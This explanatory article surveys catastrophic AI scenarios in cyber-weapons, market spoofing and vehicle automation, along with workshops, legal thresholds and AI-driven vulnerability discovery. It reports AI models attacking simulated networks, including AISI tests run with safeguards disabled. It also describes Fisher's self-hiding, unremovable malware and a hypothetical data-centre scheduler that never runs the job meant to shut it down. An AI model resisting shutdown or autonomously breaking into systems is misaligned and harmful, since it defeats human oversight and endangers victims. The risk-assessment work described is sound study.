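# Catastrophic AI scenarios within five to twenty-five years: cyber-weapons, market manipulation and failures of critical automation

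## The scenarios, the time frame and what counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophic AI scenario describes how artificial intelligence could lead to harm on a very large scale. It begins with an actor or a fault and follows a series of steps to a loss above a stated threshold, such as a million deaths or 100 billion dollars. Researchers, governments and AI companies write these scenarios for much the same reason that engineers write them for dams and reactors. The event is rare or has never happened, so nobody can estimate its likelihood by counting past cases. But people can examine the steps, find out which have already occurred somewhere, and ask what would have to go wrong for the rest to follow.

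Some of these scenarios require only the kinds of computer systems that already run hospitals, exchanges and cars, not superhuman machines. According to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral, a workshop in Arizona in February 2017 collected several of them and limited participants to realistic worst cases five to twenty-five years ahead. The programme included cyber-weapons, market manipulation and failures of safety-critical automation.

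### Three families of harm

A cyber-weapon is software built to damage, disable or spy on other people's computers. At the workshop Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist at Tufts University, described one that hides itself, evades every attempt to dismantle it and spreads from its intended target to the wider internet. For example, a government might release such a program to cripple a rival's air-defence network. Within days it could also reach hospitals, ports and banks in countries outside the conflict, and not even its makers could switch it off.

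Market manipulation means moving prices by deception. For example, a trading program might place thousands of offers to buy a share and withdraw each one before anyone can accept it. Other programs treat the offers as real demand and raise their own bids, and the manipulator sells to them at the higher price. The victims lose a little on each trade. The damage grows if a manipulator instead uses deception to lower the price, the fall forces indebted investors to sell, and their sales push the price down further.

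Safety-critical automation is software whose failure can kill people, such as the programs that steer cars, land aircraft or regulate the pressure in a chemical plant. Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond and helped to organise the workshop, cited research on making a self-driving car mistake a "stop" sign for a "yield" sign. A car that makes this mistake may enter a junction where it should have stopped. One such collision would be a local tragedy, but it could be a catastrophe if every car running the same software made the mistake on the same morning.

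In each scenario the initial harm is modest, but copying, forced selling or a fault that many machines share multiplies it. Most of the disagreement about these scenarios is over how much the harm would multiply.

Writing on AI safety covers the three families of scenarios unevenly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors, covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide range of tasks, and explicitly excludes self-driving cars. Much of the evidence on markets and vehicles therefore comes from financial economists, accident investigators and safety engineers, who measure harm in their own ways.

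### Terms from computing and finance

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software, or in its setup, that lets an intruder do something the system should forbid. An *exploit* is code or a procedure that uses the flaw. A *patch* is an update that removes the flaw, but only on machines whose owners install it, so old exploits keep working for years. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so has had no days to patch.

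An *AI agent* is a model that pursues a task over many steps, rather than answering a question and stopping as a simple chatbot does. It uses tools such as a command line or a trading interface, and chooses each step based on the result of the last. Bengio and colleagues use a definition that also includes acting with little or no human oversight. This may be the most important part for risk, because a step can go wrong with nobody watching.

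As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company's Astra model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step.

An *open-weight model* has published parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download, run and alter it. A company can close the account of a customer who misuses a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. Bengio and colleagues report that in mid-2026 open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an estimated 3 to 12 months on common benchmarks, though the gap varied by ability. If that lag holds, a dangerous skill that appears in a closed model will be available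 without supervision within about a year.

An *order book* is an exchange's list of unfilled offers to buy and sell at stated prices. If the book for a share holds one offer to sell 1,000 at 10.01 dollars and another to sell 1,000 at 10.05, anyone who wants 2,000 at once must take both, and the price rises by four cents. Traders study the book to judge how far a large order would move the price, but they can't tell from it which orders their owners intend to cancel.

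### Misuse, accident and rogue action

People often confuse three causes of harm. *Misuse* is harm that a person or group intentionally causes with AI. An *accident* is harm that nobody intends, as when a designer overlooks a case, a sensor fails or an operator types the wrong figure. *Rogue* action is behaviour by malware or an AI agent that goes beyond what its makers or operators intended. The word doesn't imply malice or awareness, since a program can do something unintended simply because somebody worded its instructions loosely.

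Accidents and rogue actions are the hardest pair to distinguish, because both surprise the owner. In an accident the system fails at its task, as when a car misreads a sign, whereas a rogue agent may well complete its task by means nobody approved, such as breaking into a neighbouring system because that is the quickest way to finish.

A single event can combine misuse, accident and rogue behaviour. Suppose an intelligence service builds malware to stop the machinery at one foreign plant, which is misuse. A programmer's error in the check that identifies the target lets the malware run elsewhere too, which is an accident. The malware then keeps copying itself and evading removal on networks its makers never meant it to reach, and by then it is rogue. Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's nuclear programme and came to light in 2010, also spread beyond its target, although it did little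 damage there and involved no AI.

The labels are useful because they point to different remedies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, groups risks on this basis into misuse, misalignment (roughly, an AI system knowingly doing what its developer would not want), mistakes, and structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems. The paper rates severe harm from mistakes as significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, on the grounds that ordinary safety engineering, especially testing, can drastically reduce the risk when there is no adversary.

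That is persuasive for a braking system, which its maker can test for years. It is much less persuasive for the malware in the example, because its makers can hardly test it on the open internet and the programmer's error does harm only if someone chooses to release the weapon. Remedies that would work against an accident or an attack alone can fail when an event combines the two.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and it places loss of control under malfunctions, alongside unreliability. The two schemes treat misuse the same way but differ on whether loss of control is a kind of malfunction. Both leave room for harm without a single culprit. For example, if a hundred trading programs each sell when prices fall, as their designers intended, they can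 together cause a crash without any crime, bug or disobedience.

### From 2022 to 2042

Five to twenty-five years from 2017 means 2022 to 2042. By December 2026 nearly a quarter of that window has passed, and computer intrusion in particular has gone from speculation to documented cases. Bengio and colleagues note in the Singapore document that the AI developer Anthropic reported that its model was misused in 2025 for a largely automated set of cyberattacks. They also write that, as of July 2026, scientists broadly expected the stronger abilities of a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, to spread and disrupt cybersecurity within months. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* listed a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for public download, among the developments that had underscored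 growing risks.

Some steps in a scenario from 2017 have therefore already happened and can be checked, while others still rest on judgement. The window covers when a scenario could happen, which doesn't mean that it will. A scenario that has not come true by 2026 has not been proved wrong, because the window has some fifteen years left to run.

Newer forecasts tend to cover shorter periods, so comparing their numbers with older ones requires care. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, covered only 2025 to 2030. A 10 percent chance of catastrophe in five years, if it stayed constant, would amount to about 34 percent over twenty, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all four five-year periods is 0.9⁴, or roughly 0.66. The two figures would seem to disagree if they were quoted without their time spans.

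### Where the line for "catastrophic" runs

Legislators, companies and researchers use the same word for harms of very different sizes. California's law on the most powerful AI models, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the line at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than one billion dollars in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

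- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- committed a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Under this wording, a billion-dollar cyberattack appears to fall outside the definition if a criminal closely directs the model, because a human is overseeing its conduct. The law also applies only to broadly trained models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, so it will usually not cover the specialised software in a car or a trading firm.

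New York eventually adopted the same figures. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act originally set the threshold at 100 or more people, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amending text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets it at more than 50, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An earlier version of California's bill also used 100, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. No finding about AI supports choosing one number over the other, so they are best read as political compromises about when a developer's duties begin.

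OpenAI uses two thresholds for catastrophic harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal obligations, adopts the one-billion-dollar figure and a threshold of more than 50 deaths, but omits the serious injuries that California counts. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own safety policy, sets a far higher bar for "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising that policy, so this threshold may have changed since.

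The MIT survey's figure for deaths is higher still. Its examples of catastrophic harm are more than one million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in damage, and intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

The survey's threshold is 100 times California's in dollars and 20,000 times California's in people. California treats one billion dollars as equivalent to 50 casualties, or 20 million dollars per casualty, while the survey's figures work out at 100,000 dollars per death. Neither ratio is meant as the price of a life. But under the survey's definition, a cyberattack or a market collapse will almost always reach the financial threshold long before it reaches the one for deaths.

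Whether a market scenario counts as a catastrophe depends on how monetary loss is defined. California and New York both exclude "loss of value of equity", meaning falls in share prices. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US shares lost close to a trillion dollars in value and regained most of it, all in little more than half an hour. Neither law would count any of that loss. There is a good case for the exclusion, since a fall in price that is later reversed destroys nothing, but it means the statutes leave out almost all the harm from market scenarios, one of the three kinds considered here.

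### A scale of losses

The events below illustrate the thresholds. No AI agent caused any of them, and the amounts are rounded.

| Loss in dollars | Event or threshold | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 million | Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, 2021 | The ransom it paid to hackers, without the cost of the shutdown |
| 460 million | Knight Capital, a US trading firm, 2012 | The firm's loss from 45 minutes of faulty automated trading |
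| 1 billion | Line in California and New York law | Property damage or loss in one incident |
| 5.4 billion | Faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, 2024 | An insurer's estimate of direct losses at the largest US companies |
| 10 billion | NotPetya, self-spreading malware, 2017 | A US government estimate of worldwide damage |
| 100 billion | Line in the MIT survey | Total damage |
| 125 billion | Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | Damage in the prices of the time |
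| Hundreds of billions | OpenAI's 2025 line for severe harm | Economic damage |
| A few trillion to over 10 trillion | US financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 | Range of estimates of lost output |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Other traders gained much of what Knight Capital lost, so the country as a whole lost much less than 460 million dollars. NotPetya halted ports and factories, and their lost output was not a gain for anyone else. In dollars, NotPetya's losses were ten times the statutory threshold and a tenth of the survey's. Hurricanes and financial crises have exceeded that 100-billion-dollar threshold, but no single cyberattack or software fault on record has.

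## How researchers find worst-case scenarios

Researchers have to imagine these catastrophes because they haven't happened. Some set up debates between imaginary attackers and defenders, some write short stories, and others combine every kind of attacker with every kind of target to see which pairings look dangerous. The choice of method affects which dangers they notice.

### The Arizona workshop

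The workshop "Envisioning and Addressing Adverse AI Outcomes" took place at Arizona State University from 24 to 26 February 2017. Its organisers were Eric Horvitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who directed the university's Origins Project. Tallinn and Elon Musk paid for it, according to TechCentral.

Each participant had to submit a worst-case scenario in advance. Four days before the meeting, Krauss (2017) and the other organisers wrote to participants that they had grouped these submissions and some further ideas into six areas: financial markets, democracy and information, war, cybersecurity, AI systems that pursue their goals with harmful side effects, and society's long-term dependence on AI. Each area had a chair and two teams, and each participant served on teams for two areas.

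The red team's job was to make the bad outcome more harmful, longer-lasting or harder to stop. The blue team looked for ways to prevent it or limit the damage, and for early signs that it was coming. In each session the chair spoke for 10 minutes, the blue team and then the red team had 15 minutes each, and everyone joined a discussion for the remaining 45 minutes.

In computer security, a red team normally tries to break into a real system. The teams in Arizona only argued about attacks and defenses, so a win meant that one side had been more persuasive, which is much weaker evidence than a successful break-in.

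### Fisher's cyber-weapon

Arizona State University's briefing paper, *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), describes a scenario for the cybersecurity session, which Kathleen Fisher chaired. An enemy's most valuable networks have few links to the outside, so a weapon inside one can rarely receive orders. Its makers must therefore let it decide what to disrupt and when. They must also word its mission loosely, because they know little about the network in advance. They make it good at hiding and able to rebuild itself if defenders destroy part of it. Each of these choices makes sense for a weapon, but together they produce a program that is extremely hard to stop if it gets out.

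The technology then passes from armies to criminals, who use it against banks, companies and the police. A program that misjudges these less predictable surroundings might disable a flight control centre or a stock exchange. The contributors suggested off switches and expiry dates, but thought it very hard to limit such a weapon while keeping it useful. They expected the first such weapons in less than 15 years, or before 2032.

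The blue team argued that an attack with advanced AI would be easier to detect because it would need a lot of computing power and communication. The red team replied that attackers could hide it behind something innocent, such as an addictive video game. John Launchbury, who directed an office at the US military research agency DARPA, told Bloomberg that the defenders had not done well, but Arizona State University had assigned him to the red team.

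Half of the blue team's argument looks weak against the scenario as written, because the weapon's makers designed it to work with almost no communication. The other half depends on how much computing power such malware needs, which has to be tested by experiment. Researchers ran a relevant experiment with a worm in 2026.

### Wellman's market manipulation

The organisers also chose a scenario from Michael Wellman, a computer scientist, according to the University of Michigan's *Wellman participates in AI doomsday prevention workshop*. Trading is almost entirely electronic and the fastest firms profit most, so they have good reason to remove slow humans from trading decisions. People already manipulate markets by hand, for instance by placing offers they intend to withdraw, which is called *spoofing*. AI would let a manipulator act faster, operate in many places at once, and change tactics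 to evade known detection methods. In the worst case, markets would no longer perform their basic economic functions.

The blue team proposed keeping a database of known manipulation tricks and watching for matches, much as antivirus software does for malware. Wellman, who has since studied manipulation in simulated markets, thought this could be useful in finance. It would probably catch people who reuse an old trick, but the manipulator in the scenario adapts, and the database would contain only tricks that somebody had already caught.

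Wellman's scenario is also less complete than Fisher's. It has a motive and a method, but no chain of events leading from a successful manipulation to a financial crisis, and no estimate of the loss. The briefing paper left participants to work out which outcomes would be very costly.

Two researchers from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge attended the workshop. CSER said the practical lessons included a need for more work where AI safety and cybersecurity overlap, and room for new regulation in fields such as automated finance and healthcare.

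### Stories, properties and grids

In May 2017 Arizona State University hosted another workshop, this time with the Army Cyber Institute at West Point. It used a method called *threatcasting*, in which small groups write stories about threats ten years ahead and then work out how to prevent those threats. *The New Dogs of War* (Johnson, Vanatta and colleagues, 2017) reports that 47 participants produced 22 stories in two days, all set in 2027.

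The method has four phases:

1. Participants listen to experts and list the points that seem important.
2. Groups of three or four roll 20-sided dice to select one point from each talk. They invent a person living in the future those points suggest, describe what happens to that person, and go over the event again from the adversary's side, asking what technology and training it would take.
3. The groups work backwards to the present. They list "gates", which are things defenders could do along the way, and "flags", which are events outside the defenders' control that would signal the threat's approach.
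4. The organisers compare the stories, looking for patterns and for subjects that nobody covered.

In one story, a blackmailer shows a bank's programmer a compromising video and demands that she add code to its trading programs. The programs would sell millions of shares at once, prices would briefly collapse, and the blackmailer's friends would make billions by betting on the fall. Because the sales are real and the deception took place on a commuter train, the blue team's database would be little help.

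*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) grew out of a workshop held in Oxford a few days before the one in Arizona. The report began with the properties of AI instead of a story, and then used scenarios to illustrate its reasoning. One property is that a program that can do a task once can usually do it many more times at little extra cost. For example, writing a fraudulent email tailored to one victim takes time and skill, so criminals save such emails for valuable targets. If software does the research and the writing, they can send tailored emails to almost anyone.

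Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, and only deliberate harm. They left out accidents and harm that arises when many people with no bad intentions interact. The Arizona workshop's scope included both. In one of its scenarios, a program that assigns computing jobs in a data centre starts prioritizing its own jobs. The engineers submit a job to shut it down, but the program never assigns that job to a machine.

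A more systematic approach is to break a whole field of risk into parts and recombine them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation SaferAI did this for cyberattacks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They listed attackers (from hobbyists to the most capable states), targets (such as hospitals and banks) and types of attack, which together gave 560 combinations. They removed the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence networks, and favoured kinds of attack that had been common in the past, while adding a few novel elements for variety. They also looked for cases where AI would make an attack better, more frequent or possible for the first time.

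The three lists don't separately cover an attack's purpose or how well the victim is protected. According to the companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the level of protection can be treated as a feature of the target, and the purpose follows from the attacker and the type of attack. SaferAI bases its estimates of financial loss on the scenarios that remain.

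### One scenario taken apart

Brundage and colleagues wrote a story about WannaLaugh, a fictional piece of ransomware (malware that locks people's data until they pay). The table divides the story into parts and adds the evidence that would help to judge each one.

| Part | In the story | What would help to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Organised crime groups in eastern Europe | How soon criminals obtain tools that large companies use for defence |
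| Means | Ransomware that keeps gaining new exploits from an AI-assisted search for flaws | How many unknown flaws such a search finds, and at what cost |
| Steps | Criminals adopt the search tools; the malware spreads from household gadgets to phones and laptops; owners pay; software makers strike back with code that disables infected machines | Whether each step has happened before, alone or with others |
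| Target | Older devices, most of them without current patches | How many are still in use |
| Harm | Ransoms of 300 euros from tens of millions of people, millions of ruined devices, and failures of heating and lighting | What share of victims pay, and what repairs cost |

If 20 million of WannaLaugh's victims paid, the ransoms would total 6 billion euros, well above the billion-dollar threshold in California's law. Ransoms alone would reach the MIT survey's threshold of 100 billion dollars only if around 300 million people paid, which is probably most of the victims in the story. WannaLaugh therefore meets the law's definition of a catastrophe, but not the survey's unless the outages cost far more than the ransoms.

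Engineers have two standard ways to examine such a chain. An *event tree* starts with the first fault or attack and branches forward at each point where a defence may hold or fail. A *fault tree* starts with the harm and works back through everything that could have caused it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the large-scale use of both to a US study of reactor safety published in 1975.

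Working backwards helps here because the heating and lighting in the story fail partly because of the malware and partly because of the countermeasures, which ruin millions more devices. Someone who started with the criminals and asked only what they would do next could easily miss the second cause. A table with a single row for the target can miss such causes too. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends that a model of one system allow for attacks that spread to others.

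### Weaknesses of scenario writing

Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less probable. Suppose WannaLaugh needs five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. With ten such steps it falls to 11 percent. Yet people often judge the more detailed story to be more likely. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US–Soviet relations, and another group estimated the probability of the break alone. The first group gave the higher probability, although the invasion and the break can't both happen unless the break does.

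Scenario writers can reply that they don't expect events to follow the script, and that each story represents a family of routes to the same harm. Brundage and colleagues, for example, said that their scenarios were not definitive forecasts. If ten independent routes each had a 3 percent chance, the chance that at least one would occur would be about 26 percent. This is a good answer only if the writers have looked for the other nine routes, which a workshop that spends 85 minutes on one version hasn't done.

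Murray and colleagues face the same problem when they decide how finely to divide an attack. Experts find small steps easier to estimate, but a model built from small steps omits every route that nobody wrote down. They leave out steps the attack doesn't need to succeed, and stop dividing when choosing sub-steps would add more error than making a single overall judgement.

Experts also base their scenarios on what they already know. The reading list for the Arizona market session had two items, a Robert Harris thriller and a paper that Wellman had co-written. Five people on the Arizona team lists had been at the Oxford workshop days earlier, including Brundage and Avin, who had chaired it. Where the three 2017 workshops agree, it is partly because some people attended more than one. The threatcasting stories are also suspiciously alike. In many of them the attackers work slowly and in secret,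 and a person usually discovers them. Johnson and colleagues asked whether quick attacks would still be possible in 2027, but it seems at least as likely that the stories are similar because a group with many soldiers and security officials enjoyed writing about investigators.

The designers of these methods know about the problem. Johnson and colleagues used dice because people otherwise choose easy points that fit their own view of the future, and they deliberately invited some young participants and outsiders. The SaferAI grid brings up combinations that might not occur to anyone in conversation. Both remedies help somewhat, but the dice can select only from what the invited speakers said, and the grid can combine only categories that somebody has already listed. Favouring attacks with a long history also makes researchers less likely to find unprecedented events, which a search for worst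 cases is meant to find.

Finally, researchers learn little from a scenario that nobody can check. Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to prove wrong, whereas a prediction of ten times more damage can be compared with later losses. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, found that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, with few ways to assign probabilities to scenarios or compare them. Even numerical predictions are hard to test against past data, because estimates of damage vary widely between sources and public databases of software flaws don't usually record whether AI played a part.

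Jackson and colleagues argue that building a model is useful even before it contains any numbers, because it exposes assumptions and shows where evidence is missing. A fire drill is useful in a similar way, since it can reveal a locked door even if the building never burns. The threatcasting flags go further by giving later readers something specific to look for, but they help only if someone goes back and checks.

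Parts of Fisher's scenario can now be checked in this way. In August 2016 DARPA held a contest for programs that found and repaired software flaws without human help, and the winner then came last in a tournament against human teams. The Arizona briefing paper predicted that such programs would improve as chess and Go programs had, starting as weak players and soon overtaking people. Ten years later, the skill of OpenAI's Astra at finding and exploiting unknown flaws bears out that forecast. The forecast of a weapon that escapes and can't be removed without doing too much damage has not yet been borne out.

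## How AI finds software flaws, and the race to patch them

Fisher's weapon, WannaLaugh and every other cyber scenario need a way into other people's computers. A stolen password is one way in, but it usually opens only one account. A flaw in widely used software opens every machine that runs it until the owner installs a patch, so scenarios of large-scale harm usually start with such a flaw. AI has made these flaws much cheaper to find, but repairing them still depends largely on people. Much of the dispute over AI and cybersecurity is about what happens between a flaw's discovery and its repair.

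### From flaw to patch

Suppose a hospital's website shows patients their bills, and each bill has a number. The programmer forgot to make the site check that a bill belongs to the person requesting it. That omission is the vulnerability. A script that requests other people's bills and saves them is an exploit, and the patch is a line or two of code that adds the missing check.

Programmers have long searched for flaws by feeding a program millions of malformed inputs and seeing which ones crash it. This method would miss the hospital's mistake, because the site doesn't crash when it shows a stranger's bill. A language model can read the code, infer what the programmer intended and notice where the code does something else. It can also write an exploit, run it on a test copy and revise it until it works. An attacker would use the exploit to break in, and a defender would use it to prove that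 the flaw is real.

Someone who wants a flaw fixed reports it privately to the people who maintain the software. By convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after the discovery, or around 45 days after a patch comes out if that happens first (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). The delay gives users time to update. AI can draft both the report and the patch, but somebody has to confirm that the patch fixes the flaw without breaking anything else. For serious flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, a patch took two weeks on average.

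A patch also reveals the flaw it fixes, since anyone can compare the code before and after. Security researchers call such a flaw an *n-day* because it has been public for some number of days, n. In November 2026 Google's threat researchers described an attack program, exploit_agent, that makes this comparison by itself. They found it on an attacker's exposed server, according to *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026). It monitored popular web applications for security updates, identified what each one fixed, then wrote and launched an exploit.

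The victims were mainly French media, entertainment and education websites, and a person had built the system and chosen the targets, according to YAC News' *AI now hacks on its own* (2026). Google's researchers thought that attackers might now do better with n-days than by hunting for unknown flaws, because patches arrive in a steady supply. (An experimental AI worm also used newly disclosed flaws in 2026.)

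Developers sometimes repair a project's current source code but leave the repair out of the version that people run, so the fix is visible before users can install it. The researcher Roi Nisimi calls these omissions "backport gaps". According to *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), looking for them used to be very hard and is now very easy.

### The exposure window

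The *exposure window* is the time from the first usable exploit until the owner installs the patch. If an owner installs a patch ten days after its release, the window lasts eight days if attackers need two days from the release to build an exploit, and there is no window if they need four weeks.

Now suppose 100,000 machines run the flawed program, and the number without the patch halves every *h* days. If the exploit arrives *T* days after the patch, the share of machines still exposed is 0.5^(T/h).

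| Exploit arrives after | Unpatched machines halve every | Share exposed on arrival | Machines exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 14 days | 25% | 25,000 |
| 2 days | 14 days | 91% | 91,000 |
| 2 days | 7 days | 82% | 82,000 |
| 2 days | 1 day | 25% | 25,000 |

The number of exposed machines more than triples from the first row to the second, even though owners patch at the same speed. Patching twice as fast barely helps. The share of machines exposed depends only on the ratio of *T* to *h*, so if exploits arrive 14 times sooner, owners must patch 14 times faster to keep that share the same. If 5 percent of the machines are old devices that never receive the patch, at least 5,000 stay exposed however quickly the others are patched.

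The figures in the table are invented, but an exploit within two days is realistic. YAC News reports that in late August 2026 security researchers used language models to build working exploits for two flaws in PaperCut, a print management system, within a day of disclosure. Attackers had begun to use those flaws before a fix existed. When that happens, every machine running the flawed software is exposed from the start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now wants organisations to connect less equipment to the internet and to patch in hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Connecting less equipment may be the more practical measure, because a machine that attackers can't reach can wait longer for its patch.

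### What the tests have measured

In an early contest, DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, seven machines attacked and defended programs that the organisers had written for the event and that ran on a stripped-down operating system. The result was therefore weak evidence of how such machines would cope with ordinary software.

For DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, whose source code anyone may read and reuse. Competing systems earned points for finding a flaw, proving that it existed and patching it correctly, and the rules prohibited human help, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. DARPA (2024) reported that systems in the 2024 semifinal found 22 planted flaws and patched 15.

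A year later, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the finalists found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Each successful task cost about 152 dollars. The totals combine seven teams' results, so they overstate what any one system could do. But they show that machines could already both find and repair flaws, for far less than a specialist's wages.

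Most of the prominent tests of 2026 have measured how well models can attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks that a model must break into and take over without help. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control equipment. A third, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and AISI considers it the hardest of the three.

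| Tested in 2026 | Model | Range | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| Results published in December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
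| Results published in December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Results published in December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The April figures are from the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and the May figures are from Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. In April, Mythos Preview also solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level puzzles, each of which tests a single skill. No model had solved any puzzle at that level before April 2025.

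The two older ranges were easy targets in important ways, because they had no defenders and did not penalize a model for setting off alarms. In The Last Ones, AISI had also planted a weak route for the model to find. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The two Astra models had to find their own route, and AISI saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in its ranges before.

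Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solution, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five-hour figure in the headline is from the best run.

Several conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. Zero Energy had automated controls but no security team watching, so the test can't show whether the models would have escaped notice. The network was smaller than most companies' networks. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, roughly as if someone had already got them into the network, but without login credentials. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless considers the result "a floor, not a ceiling",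 and lists these limits.

The lack of a security team in the tests is their most serious limitation for predicting real attacks, because a slow intruder who trips alarms gets thrown out. Still, the models are clearly improving. In April the best model usually failed on a weakly defended network, and by December two models were succeeding every time on a well-defended one. AISI designed its Zero Energy test to remain challenging for some time, but it was beaten the first time it was used.

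Evidence from real software supports this. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and judged 400 of them serious. Anthropic published both figures and stood to benefit from impressive ones, but the companies were searching their own code and had to fix what they found.

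### A head start for defenders

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It offered the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, whose founding partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic hoped that defenders could fix the most important software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic (2026) wrote at the launch that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In May the company said that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model.

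OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk. It released the model with safeguards against hacking and, through a programme called Daybreak, reserved a more permissive version for approved security specialists, whom it monitors. Both approaches rely on the company choosing the right people and will lose their value once open-weight models catch up, which may happen within a year.

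Defenders have found it difficult to use. By 22 May Anthropic's roughly 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws, mostly in their own software. Anthropic itself had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked the company to slow down.

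By November the total had reached 37,966. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) noted that Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 as fixed, and called this "a staggering failure". The count from VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, is too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, found 629 patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard, including those that maintainers had fixed without replying to the report.

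It is probably fairest to measure fixes against the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, about 12 percent of which had been fixed. Many of those reports were recent, so the share should rise. Neither count includes repairs that Glasswing's corporate partners made to their own products, which outsiders can't see.

The complaint about quality is stronger. A volunteer may spend an evening checking a false report that took almost no effort to send. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, spent hours on five "confirmed" Mythos findings in May and ended up with one low-severity flaw. Of 34 later reports that curl published, its developers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck. Anthropic says that 94.2 percent of its checked findings are genuine, but outside reviewers had checked only about a sixth of the total, and the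 figure doesn't cover the rest.

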